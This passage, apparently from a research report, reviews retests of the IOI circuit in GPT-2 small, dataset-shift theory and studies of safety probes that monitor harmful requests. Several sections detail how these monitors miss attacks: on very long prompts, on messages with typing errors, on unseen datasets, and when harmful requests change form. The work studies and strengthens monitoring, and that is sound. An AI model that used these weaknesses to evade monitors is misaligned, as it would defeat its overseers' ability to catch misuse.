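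For IOI, mean ablation leaves intact the model's prediction that the next word is a name, so it tests only how the model determines which name. Setting activations to zero would also test whatever makes the model predict a name. The 87 per cent is therefore a sound measurement, but of something narrower than how GPT-2 small completes these sentences.

### The worst prompts

An average can also hide prompts on which a circuit fails completely. To look for them, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, took 1,000 IOI prompts and 1,000 prompts with three different names, and combined them in all one million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the first prompt and filled the ablated parts with activations from the second. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for the next token and the circuit's, which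 is 0 when the two agree exactly and has no upper limit. (They also derive how many samples such a search needs.)

The divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst pair. The prompt in that pair was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and the replacement activations came from a sentence in which Daniel gives a drink. The model's answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's three strongest candidates were "them", "the" and "Daniel".

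Most of that average comes from a harsh choice of replacements. With the dataset's original pairs, in which the two sentences have the same object and place but different names, the average divergence fell to 0.59 and the maximum to 8.83. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher test by arguing that the three-step algorithm doesn't use the object or the place, so changing them outside the circuit should do no harm. This is a good argument against the algorithm as a complete account of the model's output, but weaker evidence about the narrower claim from 2022, which concerned only the choice between two names.

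The absolute sizes of the divergences may also be unreliable. In two of the ten worst pairs, the circuit's listed first choice is the same correct name that the model chose, although a divergence above 13 would normally mean that the circuit gave the model's answer almost no probability.

The circuit still failed on some inputs in the milder test. In all ten of the worst cases the authors print, it named the giver when the model named the recipient. Four of the ten involve a kiss, three a necklace and one a ring, although the dataset contains eight objects. The authors suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the gift is romantic. But they noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and the other two cases involve basketballs, so it is safer to conclude that the object matters in some way.

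The authors also tested a circuit that did better. It completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where the next two digits should be above 94. With matched replacements, this greater-than circuit had an average divergence of 0.08 and a maximum of 0.60. Even with the harsher replacements, its top prediction matched the model's in all ten worst cases.

### Different mechanisms for different name orders

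Half of the original prompts mention the recipient first ("When Mary and John went…") and the other half mention the giver first ("When John and Mary went…"). Wang and colleagues averaged over both. Miller and colleagues had already found higher faithfulness when the giver came first, which suggested that the order matters.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly. Their method, which needs no ablated averages, starts from the heads that affect the answer and identifies what made each one attend to a particular token. It removes small pieces of earlier components' contributions, most influential first, until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention, and the method traces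 them back in the same way.

The team grouped the GPT-2 small circuits by similarity and found two clearly separate clusters, one for each name order. The 15 templates made no clear difference within a cluster. The clusters shared many signals, but head 9.9, one of the three name movers, received very different ones in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to the marked name. This cannot work when the recipient is named first, and in that case the head uses more general cues about parallel structure and repetition.

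So the circuit has at least two ways of finding the recipient, and both were present in the original prompts. The descriptions of these ways are less certain than the split between them, because a language model wrote the signal labels from top examples and the labels may fail on other text. In the paper's own test, 63 per cent of the GPT-2 small signals had a label that distinguished the signal's top examples from random ones.

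The split also does not hold in other models. Circuits in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, grouped by template wording instead of name order.

Rai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with ablation. They wrote variants of the IOI task that add a third person, insert a filler sentence, reverse the names, use the passive voice or replace names with letters. For each variant, they used an automated method to find a circuit containing 5 per cent of the model's connections. They then ran each circuit on a related variant and counted it as transferring if it did no worse than that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise. Of seven pairs of variants tested in GPT-2 small, six showed transfer in only one direction and one showed no transfer in either direction.

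One-way transfer is expected if one circuit contains another plus extra connections, as the DoubleIO circuit contains the original. It could also mean that two mechanisms partly overlap. Seven pairs is a small sample, and GPT-2 small answers only 60.8 per cent of the three-person prompts correctly, so a circuit for that variant explains a weak ability.

The same paper gives a reason why the 2022 test could not have detected two mechanisms. The authors mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The result scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, although a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. A high faithfulness score is therefore compatible with two mechanisms in one circuit. (Two circuits with different parts can also compute the same thing, so a difference in parts does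 not by itself prove a difference in mechanism.)

### The prompts that the model gets wrong

GPT-2 small sometimes names the giver even on the original kind of prompt. If the circuit explains the model's behaviour, it should make the same mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 prompts and found 884 on which the model preferred the wrong name. They measured how often a circuit agreed with the model on these prompts and on the ones the model got right.

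They tested the 26-head circuit and three that automated methods had found. Under mean ablation, all four agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of its correct answers, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its errors. The 26-head circuit reproduced 15.2 per cent of the errors and, because the test allows only two answers, gave the right name on the rest. The largest circuit reproduced the most errors, 41.7 per cent. It has 6,498 connections, while the other automated circuits have a few hundred.

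The usual scores hardly register this failure. Errors make up 0.9 per cent of the prompts, so a program that always named the recipient would agree with the model 99.1 per cent of the time while explaining none of its mistakes. The 26-head circuit scored 0.956 on average faithfulness in the same test. (Error rates depend on the prompts and the scoring: *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on its IOI prompts at 79.7 per cent.)

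The 26-head circuit agrees with the model far less often on the model's errors than on its correct answers, and close calls explain very little of this gap. If the errors were close calls, any approximation would match the model on only about half of them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer on which the model had been about equally undecided. The circuit agreed with the model on 94.9 per cent of these correct answers and 14.8 per cent of the errors.

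The ablation method explains some of the circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. When activations from other prompts replaced averages, the same circuit reproduced 40.6 per cent of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2 per cent. Giving errors half the total weight during an automated search similarly raised agreement on errors from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

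The team had more success by adding parts. They searched 3,574 possible additions to the 26-head circuit, each a single attention head at one place in the sentence, and kept 63. They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The share of these errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell from 99.34 to 98.93 per cent. The larger circuit therefore reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers, so its average agreement with the model across all prompts barely changed.

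Two comparisons make it unlikely that arbitrary additions would have done as well. Random additions of the same size and structure brought error agreement to between 17 and 41 per cent. Shifting the circuit's scores towards the giver's name, with the same loss of correct answers, brought it to 20 per cent.

The restored heads mostly work through the old ones. When the team fed only the change in the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers in the original circuit, that circuit reproduced the model's mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts. Part of this change comes from the sentence's object. In a sentence ending "gave a bone to", for example, the team replaced what the restored heads read from "bone" with what they would read from "snack". Such substitutions brought back the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts, and 68 of those corrections disappeared when the team held the S-inhibition outputs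 fixed.

This experiment uses a different method to support the 2024 finding that the object matters, and it partly explains how. It does not confirm the romantic explanation, because it does not identify which property of the object has the effect.

The larger circuit is still an incomplete explanation. It fails to reproduce a quarter of the errors, and the additions number more than twice the original 26 heads. On another 5,200 new prompts, the loss of correct answers was 0.85 percentage points, above the team's limit of 0.5. The team treats reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

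### The verdict by date

As of September 2026, the evidence suggests that 26 attention heads reproduce about nine tenths of GPT-2 small's average lead for the recipient and nearly all of its correct choices, when tested on sentences from the original templates with mean ablation at the original places. Explaining the model's behavior on prompts that repeat the recipient's name, the influence of the object, or the model's errors requires components beyond these heads.

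| Date | Study | What it tested | What changed in the verdict | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Wang and colleagues | 26 heads on the original prompts; the full model on prompts that name the recipient twice | First version: three steps, 87 per cent faithfulness, known gaps | Not applicable |
| July 2024 | Miller and colleagues | The same circuit under other ablations and ways of averaging | The 87 per cent depends on the method, and many single prompts fit badly | The average result under the original method |
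| July 2024 | uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso | The worst of a million pairs of prompts | The object and place affect the answer, though the algorithm gives them no role | A much closer average match when replacements share the object and place |
| November 2024 | Nainani and colleagues | Prompts that name the recipient two or three times | The three steps do not describe the model there; the circuit's success comes from the ablation; 10 or 20 connections added | All 26 heads and their connections |
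| February 2026 | Franco and colleagues | A separate circuit for each correctly answered prompt | At least two ways of finding the recipient, depending on name order | Head 9.9 as a name mover in both |
| May 2026 | Rai and colleagues | Circuits found separately on variants of the task | No pair of circuits transfers in both directions | Transfer in one direction for six of seven pairs |
| September 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | Agreement with the model's errors | The 26 heads miss 85 per cent of errors; 63 additions recover most of them | 99.5 per cent agreement on correct answers; the S-inhibition heads and name movers as the route to the answer |

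## Kinds of dataset shift and what they do to probes

Most retests of the IOI circuit kept the model unchanged but gave it sentences unlike those that Wang and colleagues had used. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of difference dataset shift and have long studied it in classifiers. A spam filter, for instance, often does worse on the emails that arrive after its release than on the emails its developers tested. Research on dataset shift explains how a verdict's score can change while the model stays the same, and has produced tests that detect when the inputs have changed.

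### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input and y the correct answer for it, such as an email and whether it is spam. Dataset shift means that pairs of x and y have a different distribution in the new data:

$$P_{\text{old}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{new}}(x, y)$$

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, proposed standard definitions because researchers had been using many names for one idea, and sometimes one name for opposite ideas. Their definitions use the two ways of splitting a joint distribution into factors:

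$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer. In each kind of shift, one factor changes and the factor it is multiplied by stays the same.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example with a spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | More emails arrive in Spanish, but any given email is spam or not, as before |
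| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | Spam grows from 10 to 40 per cent of emails, but it reads as it did before |
| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | The same emails arrive, but people start to count newsletters as spam |

A covariate is an input variable, and the term covariate shift goes back to Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term only where the input determines the answer, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They call label shift "prior probability shift" and use that term only where the answer produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. In such cases, concept shift means that P(x | y) changes while P(y) stays the same. If both change at once, they consider the problem impossible to solve with the methods available in 2012.

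### What can shift when the model is frozen

To apply this scheme to "fires on dates", let x be a passage on which the feature fires, and let y record whether it fired on a date. In a frozen model, the feature always responds to the same passage in the same way, and whether the passage contains a date is fixed, so P(y | x) cannot change. If the score drops when only the inputs are new, the cause is covariate shift or sampling noise.

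The two exceptions are when the developer changes the model and when the meaning of the label changes. Suppose a feature is labelled "names of serving prime ministers". When an election replaces the prime minister, some of the feature's firings become wrong even though the sentences are the same. This change in the label's meaning is called concept shift. It also affects monitors when a company revises its rules on which requests count as harmful.

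Covariate shift alone can change a score a great deal. Suppose an explanation is right for 95 per cent of a feature's firings on web text and 60 per cent of its firings on computer code. If 98 per cent of the firings come from web text and 2 per cent from code, the overall score is

$$0.98 \times 95 + 0.02 \times 60 = 94.3 \text{ per cent.}$$

If half the inputs are web text and half are code, the score is 77.5 per cent. This figure and the first researcher's higher one are both correct, though a colleague who measured the lower one might think that the feature had changed or that the first researcher had been careless. The explanation was never good for code. The separate rates, 95 per cent on web text and 60 per cent on code, are more useful than either total because a reader can use them to work out the score for any mix.

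This calculation uses shares of firings, which can differ from shares of text. If a collection contains equal amounts of web text and code but the feature fires three times as often on code, three quarters of its firings come from code, and the score is about 69 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the new code resembles the old. Suppose the 60 per cent was the average of 80 per cent on Python and 40 per cent on C, in equal parts. If all the new code is in C, the rate for code falls to 40 per cent. A researcher who had recorded only "web" and "code" would see the rate change within one kind of input and might mistake this for concept shift. If they had also recorded the programming language, they would see that the mix had changed again, this time between languages. When a frozen feature seems to behave differently on the same kind of input, the most likely reason is that the kind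 is defined too broadly and the mix of inputs within it has changed.

### Correcting a score for a new mix

Importance weighting estimates the score on new inputs from old results. It gives each old result a weight equal to how much more common that input is in the new data:

$$\text{estimated new score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{old}}(x_i)}\, s_i$$

Here n is the number of firings the researcher checked, and s<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the explanation was right about firing i and 0 if wrong. Shimodaira used such ratios to fit statistical models, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe how to use them to estimate a classifier's errors.

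Suppose the researcher checked 1,000 firings. The explanation was right about 931 of the 980 on web text and 12 of the 20 on code. To estimate its accuracy on an even mix of web text and code, the researcher gives each web firing a weight of 0.50 / 0.98, or about 0.51, and each code firing a weight of 0.50 / 0.02, or 25. The weighted correct firings total 475 for web text and 300 for code. Dividing their sum, 775, by 1,000 gives an accuracy of 77.5 per cent, without labelling any new text.

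But the weighted score is much less certain. The original score had a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence. The weighted score has a margin of about 11 points, because 20 firings now account for half of the estimate. The researcher would do better to check a few hundred more firings on code.

The method fails for any kind of text that the original sample did not contain. Suppose the new firings are 50 per cent web text, 30 per cent code and 20 per cent server logs, and nobody checked any logs. The weight for logs would be 0.20 / 0, which is undefined, and there would be no log results to weight. The explanation could be right about all of the log firings or none of them, so the overall score could be anywhere from 65.5 to 85.5 per cent. Leaving out the logs and rescaling the other shares gives 81.9 per cent, but that is the score for web text and code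 only, not the overall score.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe the same problem in lending and call it censorship. A bank only finds out whether applicants repay if it lends to them. If its rules reject everyone below a certain income, its records cannot show whether those people would have repaid. Any estimate for them needs an assumption about how they compare with the people who got loans.

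Real text rarely comes in a few labelled kinds, so researchers have to estimate the ratios. They can train a classifier on equal numbers of old and new passages to tell the two apart. If it gives a passage an 80 per cent chance of being new, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. This works only when the two collections overlap. If the classifier is almost certain about every passage, nearly all the old results get weights close to zero, and a few unusual passages determine the answer. Bolukbasi and colleagues could tell their four corpora apart with high accuracy from BERT's activations, so reweighting the Quora questions would probably have revealed little about how neuron 221 behaves on novels.

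### Detecting a shift and judging its harm

Correcting for a shift requires detecting it first. A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many such tests on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. They added noise to the new images, rotated them or removed examples of one class, then counted how often each test detected the change.

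Tests work poorly on thousands of pixels at once, so the researchers first reduced each image to a few numbers. The ten class probabilities from a classifier trained on the old images worked best. The researchers compared old and new images on each probability with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the classifier gives 30 per cent of old images and 55 per cent of new ones a probability below 0.2 of being a seven, the gap at 0.2 is 25 percentage points. Any of the ten comparisons could produce a false alarm, so the researchers used the Bonferroni correction and reported a shift only if at least one p-value was below 0.05 / 10, or 0.005.

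This method detected 47 per cent of the shifts with 100 new images and 79 per cent with 10,000. Detection depended most on the size of the shift. The method detected 54 per cent of large shifts with only 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small ones.

The team also trained classifiers to distinguish old images from new, and tested whether they did better than chance on images held back from training. The classifiers detected only 21 per cent of shifts with 100 images and 67 per cent with 10,000, but they also identify the images most typical of the new data, so a person can look at what has changed.

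Many of the shifts that the tests detected did no harm. In one experiment, the old data showed 100 objects from angles between 0 and 175 degrees, and the new data showed them from 180 to 355 degrees. The test detected the difference easily, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests even detected a shift between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which people generally treat as random samples from one source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Two random samples would differ this much with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion, yet the difference doesn't affect accuracy. A low p-value is evidence that the data differ, but with enough data even a trivial difference will produce one.

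A test can also miss a shift that matters. Rabanser and colleagues point out that inputs can change without changing the few numbers that a test compares. Suppose someone monitors a date feature by comparing how often and how strongly it fires on old and new text. If the feature fires on product codes in the new text just as it fired on dates in the old text, the test will find nothing, even though the feature no longer detects dates.

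Rabanser and colleagues suggest judging whether a shift does harm by labelling some of the new inputs that look least like the old ones and checking the classifier's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this gave a good estimate after labelling between a thousandth and a hundredth of the images. For a feature, a researcher might read 50 firings from the least familiar passages. These are the most unusual cases, so they may overstate how much the shift lowers the overall score.

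Later work tries to raise an alarm only when performance falls. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compares a classifier with many slightly different versions of itself, all plausible given its training data. The method measures the largest disagreement between any version and the original on familiar data, and raises an alarm if the largest disagreement on new data is unusually high by comparison. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift, and it will miss a mistake that the original and all the other versions share.

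Researchers could adapt this idea to verdicts by comparing rival explanations. If "fires on dates" and "fires on a number before a month name" began to give different predictions more often, researchers could use the new text to tell which explanation fits better. They should check the feature before relying on either.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the error rate itself by combining many automatic labels with a few reliable ones. Suppose a language model checks 10,000 new firings and judges the explanation wrong for 22 per cent of them. People check another 200 and find the explanation wrong for 15 per cent, while the language model judges it wrong for 19 per cent of the same 200. The language model therefore overstates errors by about 4 points, so the corrected estimate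 is 18 per cent. On average, the correction removes the language model's bias even if its labels are poor, but poor labels make the estimate less precise.

Their method raises an alarm when the average error since release clearly exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. This average can be slow to react. If the error rate is 5 per cent for 90 days and then 40 per cent for 10 days, the average is only 8.5 per cent, so the method would raise no alarm with a tolerance of 5 points.

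### Probes and the share of harmful requests

A probe is a classifier, so all of this applies to it. AI companies use probes to monitor requests to their models because a probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it takes far less compute than having a second language model read every message.

Probes are subject to label shift as well as covariate shift, because a person's intention shapes the words they type. Suppose a probe flags 95 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. If the developers test it on equal numbers of each, 99 per cent of its alarms are correct. If those rates stay the same after release but only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a million requests produce 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 9 per cent of alarms are correct.

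The probe's outputs also reveal the shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed that comparing a classifier's outputs on old and new data is enough to estimate label shift, as long as the classifier can separate the classes. With this probe, an alarm rate of 3 per cent would mean that about (3 − 1) / (95 − 1), or 2.1 per cent, of requests are harmful.

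This estimate is reliable only while the two detection rates stay the same. If the harmful requests change in form and the probe now flags 40 per cent of them, the alarm rate falls to 1.8 per cent. The same formula then gives a harmful share of 0.9 per cent, although the true share is still 2.1 per cent. An operator who watches only the number of alarms can't tell this failure from a fall in misuse.

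### The same text under different computing settings

In practice, a frozen model's response to the same input can vary slightly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the number format and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested whether this affects probes, using 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The two tasks were recognising favourable film reviews and spam text messages. Khatri trained each probe under one setting and compared its decisions on the same examples under others.

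About 0.076 per cent of the probes' decisions changed when they read the prompt, compared with 2.8 per cent when they read the twentieth token that the model generated. The rate is higher at the twentieth token mainly because rounding occasionally changes which token the model picks next, and the two runs then continue with different text. Where the runs had produced matching tokens, 0.15 per cent of decisions changed at the twentieth token, compared with 12.9 per cent where the tokens had diverged. With the most precise number format, changing the batch size altered neither the text nor any of 201,960 decisions.

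These changes barely affected average accuracy. At the twentieth token, it moved by 0.31 points on average, about a ninth of the share of decisions that changed, because the changes mostly cancelled out. In total, 6,671 decisions switched from one class to the other and 6,813 switched the opposite way. Anyone retesting a probe, feature or circuit should therefore compare the results example by example.

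Both tasks are easy, and the probes' scores were mostly far from the dividing line. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they have harder cases to separate and must raise very few false alarms.

### Typing errors and unfamiliar datasets

A typing error changes the input but usually not what the writer means. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how typing errors affect a probe for Llama 3.1 8B that separates malicious messages, such as scams and attempts to override the model's instructions, from ordinary ones. The study used 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets. The probe reads the activations at a single token at the end of the user's message.

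The team set the probe to flag 1 per cent of harmless messages, and on clean text it caught 97.4 per cent of malicious ones. After the team added common spelling, capitalisation and punctuation errors, changing an average of 3.3 characters per message, the probe caught 85.4 per cent. The share it missed rose more than fivefold, from 2.6 to 14.6 per cent. AUROC, the usual summary score, fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. It measures the chance that a randomly chosen malicious message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

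A language model acting as judge compared responses to clean and altered messages, including some with much heavier errors, and found that the models had understood the request in the same way in 94.6 per cent of pairs. However, the models' activations at the mistyped word rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, more than the 34.6 degrees that typically separate the final activations of two unrelated prompts. Most of this effect disappeared within about ten tokens.

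A typing error near the token can therefore disrupt a probe that reads only that token, while probes that combined the whole message lost at most 0.5 points. Their advantage shrank when the team put errors throughout the message as a stress test. Two designs that can concentrate on the most informative tokens then lost about 4 points, and one that averages over all tokens lost 16.8. For the single-token probe, training on messages with typing errors reduced the original 12-point loss to 3.7 points. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activations at the end of that text reduced the loss to 0.6 points.

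The team chose the mix of errors itself, so the 12-point loss is not an estimate of the loss with real users. The paper also reports a far larger loss unrelated to typing. When the researchers trained on 28 datasets and tested on the remaining one, AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe's design. On the seven held-out datasets that contained both malicious and harmless messages, the single-token probe caught 38.9 per cent of the malicious ones at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The 97.4 per cent figure is accurate for new messages from the same 29 sources, which do not include a company's users.

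### Prompts much longer than the training data

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one kind of input was mostly missing from the training data. The Google DeepMind team built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but mostly left out very long prompts because of the cost, then tested the probes on all three. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mainly computer code, and the team built the long prompts that requested help with attacks in a similar way.

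| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Same attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 29.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention-trained probe, highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
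| Sliding-window probe, which the team selected | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed about one short attack in seven and nearly every long one. It scores each token and averages the scores, so a few relevant tokens barely change the average in a long text. Suppose 100 tokens of a request score +5 and all other tokens score −1. In a 200-token prompt the average is +2, but in a 900,000-token prompt it is −0.999. The attention probe weights some tokens more than others, but it still averages over the whole text and has much the same problem.

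Taking the highest scores instead creates the opposite problem. The more tokens a harmless prompt contains, the more likely it is that some will score highly, and one such probe flagged 44 per cent of ordinary long prompts. The team's chosen design moves a ten-token window along the text, calculates a weighted average in each window and uses the highest. It missed 3 per cent of long attacks even though it was trained without long prompts. The attention probe did slightly better when trained on long prompts, but this required 22 times the resources.

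Importance weighting could not have predicted the 87.9 per cent, because there were no results on long prompts to weight. The sliding window's success shows that the activations contained the information, so the earlier probes failed because of how they combined it. Under this report's definitions, the new design is a new method. It gives Google a better monitor but does not change the finding that the attention probe fails on long prompts.

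A probe can do poorly on a kind of input even when its training data included examples of it. The selected probe was trained on multi-turn conversations but missed 26 per cent of the attacks in the multi-turn test conversations. These differed from the training ones, and some of the attacks were probably hard for any classifier, since Gemini missed 13.5 per cent. The team also chose each probe's threshold by counting a false alarm on an everyday request ten times as much as a missed attack, which accepts more misses in return for fewer false alarms.

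The team got its lowest overall error by having the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain 8 per cent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The margins of error are wide, but the combination makes sense because a general language model is less tied to the probe's training inputs.

### A probe that kept its advantage

Probes sometimes work on new inputs. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list of eight pairs, each assigning a task to a person or thing, followed by unrelated tokens and a question about one of the pairs. The models often named the wrong task. The researchers trained a probe to read the right task from the model's activations, and treated disagreement between the probe and the model's answer as a sign of error. Each answer's score is the probe's confidence if the two agree, and the negative of that confidence if they disagree.

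Across 16 models, this score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079 AUROC on average. For six models, the researchers then froze the probes and changed the inputs. The average advantage over these six was 0.120 under the original conditions, 0.110 with new words in the pairs, 0.104 with new distracting prose and 0.086 with a different amount of distracting text. All six models kept some advantage under each change.

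The results compare the probe with the model's confidence, which may also get worse on new inputs. If the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.70 and the confidence measure's from 0.75 to 0.60, the probe's advantage would still be 0.10. So the experiment supports choosing the probe over the model's confidence under these shifts, but it does not show that the probe detects as many errors as before. The task is also artificial, and each shift changes one known element of the prompt, so these shifts are much milder than going from short prompts to a million tokens.

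When the researchers combined new prose with either new words or a different amount of distraction, the probe's average advantage over the model's own confidence fell to about 0.07. The probe kept an advantage in five of the six models. In the sixth, OLMoE-1B-7B, it became worse than the model's own confidence, by 0.081 in one combination and 0.149 in the other. That model had started with the smallest advantage, 0.018, and the probe had stayed ahead under each change alone, so testing the changes one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

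## Telling a refuted finding from a narrowed one or an artefact

When new evidence conflicts with a verdict, the verdict may be false, or it may be true of fewer inputs than its wording implied. Either the original result or the new one may be an artefact, produced by how the experiment was run and not by the model. Or several explanations may fit all the measurements so far, so no one can yet tell which is right. The table applies a test for each of these four outcomes to the invented date feature.

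| Outcome | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The original method fails on fresh inputs from inside the stated scope | The claim was "fires on dates in Wikipedia text", but on new Wikipedia passages only 60 per cent of firings fall on dates |
| Narrowed | The original method still succeeds on fresh inputs of the original kind, but fails on another kind that the wording covered | The claim was "fires on dates", and it holds in Wikipedia but not in server logs |
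| Artefact | The conflict disappears when both sides use one method on the same inputs, or the method gives the same result where the claim is known to be false | A colleague counted firings one token after a date as misses, and the original counting rule removes the disagreement |
| Undecided | The explanations make the same prediction for every input tested so far | "Dates" and "a number before a month name" both fit, and nobody has tried a plant catalogue |

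Checking for an artefact first makes sense because the other tests assume both measurements are sound. A paper usually makes several claims, and one may hold even if another fails.

### Two accounts of how a network combines permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement, such as a shuffle of five cards. There are 120 such shuffles, and doing two in a row always has the same effect as doing one of the 120. Two research groups trained small networks to take any two shuffles and name the combined one. With only 14,400 possible pairs, the researchers could run every input, so no later input could surprise them. The groups still reached contradictory conclusions, and Lan and colleagues use this dispute as their main argument for auditing interpretability research.

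*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with every possible answer. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. Adding 5 and 9 means turning by 150 degrees and then by 270, a total of 420 degrees, which leaves the hand at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Testing a candidate answer means turning back by that many hours and checking what angle is left over. A turn by an angle θ corresponds to a 2 × 2 matrix whose trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is 2 cos θ. The trace reaches its maximum of 2 for 2 o'clock, where no angle is left over, and is 1.73 for 3 o'clock, where 30 degrees are left over.

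For shuffles a and b and a candidate answer c, the score is

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where ρ turns a shuffle into a matrix and c<sup>−1</sup> is the shuffle that undoes c. The network mainly used a set of 4 × 4 matrices for which the trace equals the number of cards back in their original places, minus one. Only the right answer puts all five cards back, so only it scores 4. These scores, together with a simpler one that records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's logits.

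Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of even and odd. They found neurons that sort shuffles by where a card goes. (The sets into which these neurons sort the shuffles are called cosets.) One such neuron checks whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to place j, and the second shuffle takes whatever is in place k and moves it to place 1. The card ends up in place 1 only if j and k are the same. The neuron adds one number for j and another for k:

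| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if j is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number if k is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If j and k match, the sum is zero. If j is 4 and k is 2, the sum is 4 and the neuron fires, which favours answers that put the card somewhere other than place 1. If j is 2 and k is 4, the sum is −4. The network sets negative sums to zero, so it needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect this case. Checking all 25 combinations of starting and final place identifies the shuffle.

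The two accounts predict nearly the same logits. A network that counts how many cards a candidate puts in the right place gets the trace plus one, so we cannot tell from the logits whether it counted cards or multiplied matrices. Stander and colleagues therefore intervened on the network, for example by making negative sums positive instead of setting them to zero. This change lowered the network's loss, a measure of its errors, as expected if all that matters is whether a sum is zero.

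Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed how the two accounts fit together. The 4 × 4 matrices move five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space so that each point lands where one of the five had been. The five numbers in the table are like the heights of those points. Where a point lands tells you where a card goes, so a neuron can follow the matrices and sort the cards at the same time. The neurons did both in every network the team examined.

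Both earlier papers missed how the neurons work together. In the new account, all 25 combinations use the same five heights. Any two shuffles then produce the same 25 sums in a different order, so an idealised network that is correct on one pair is correct on all of them.

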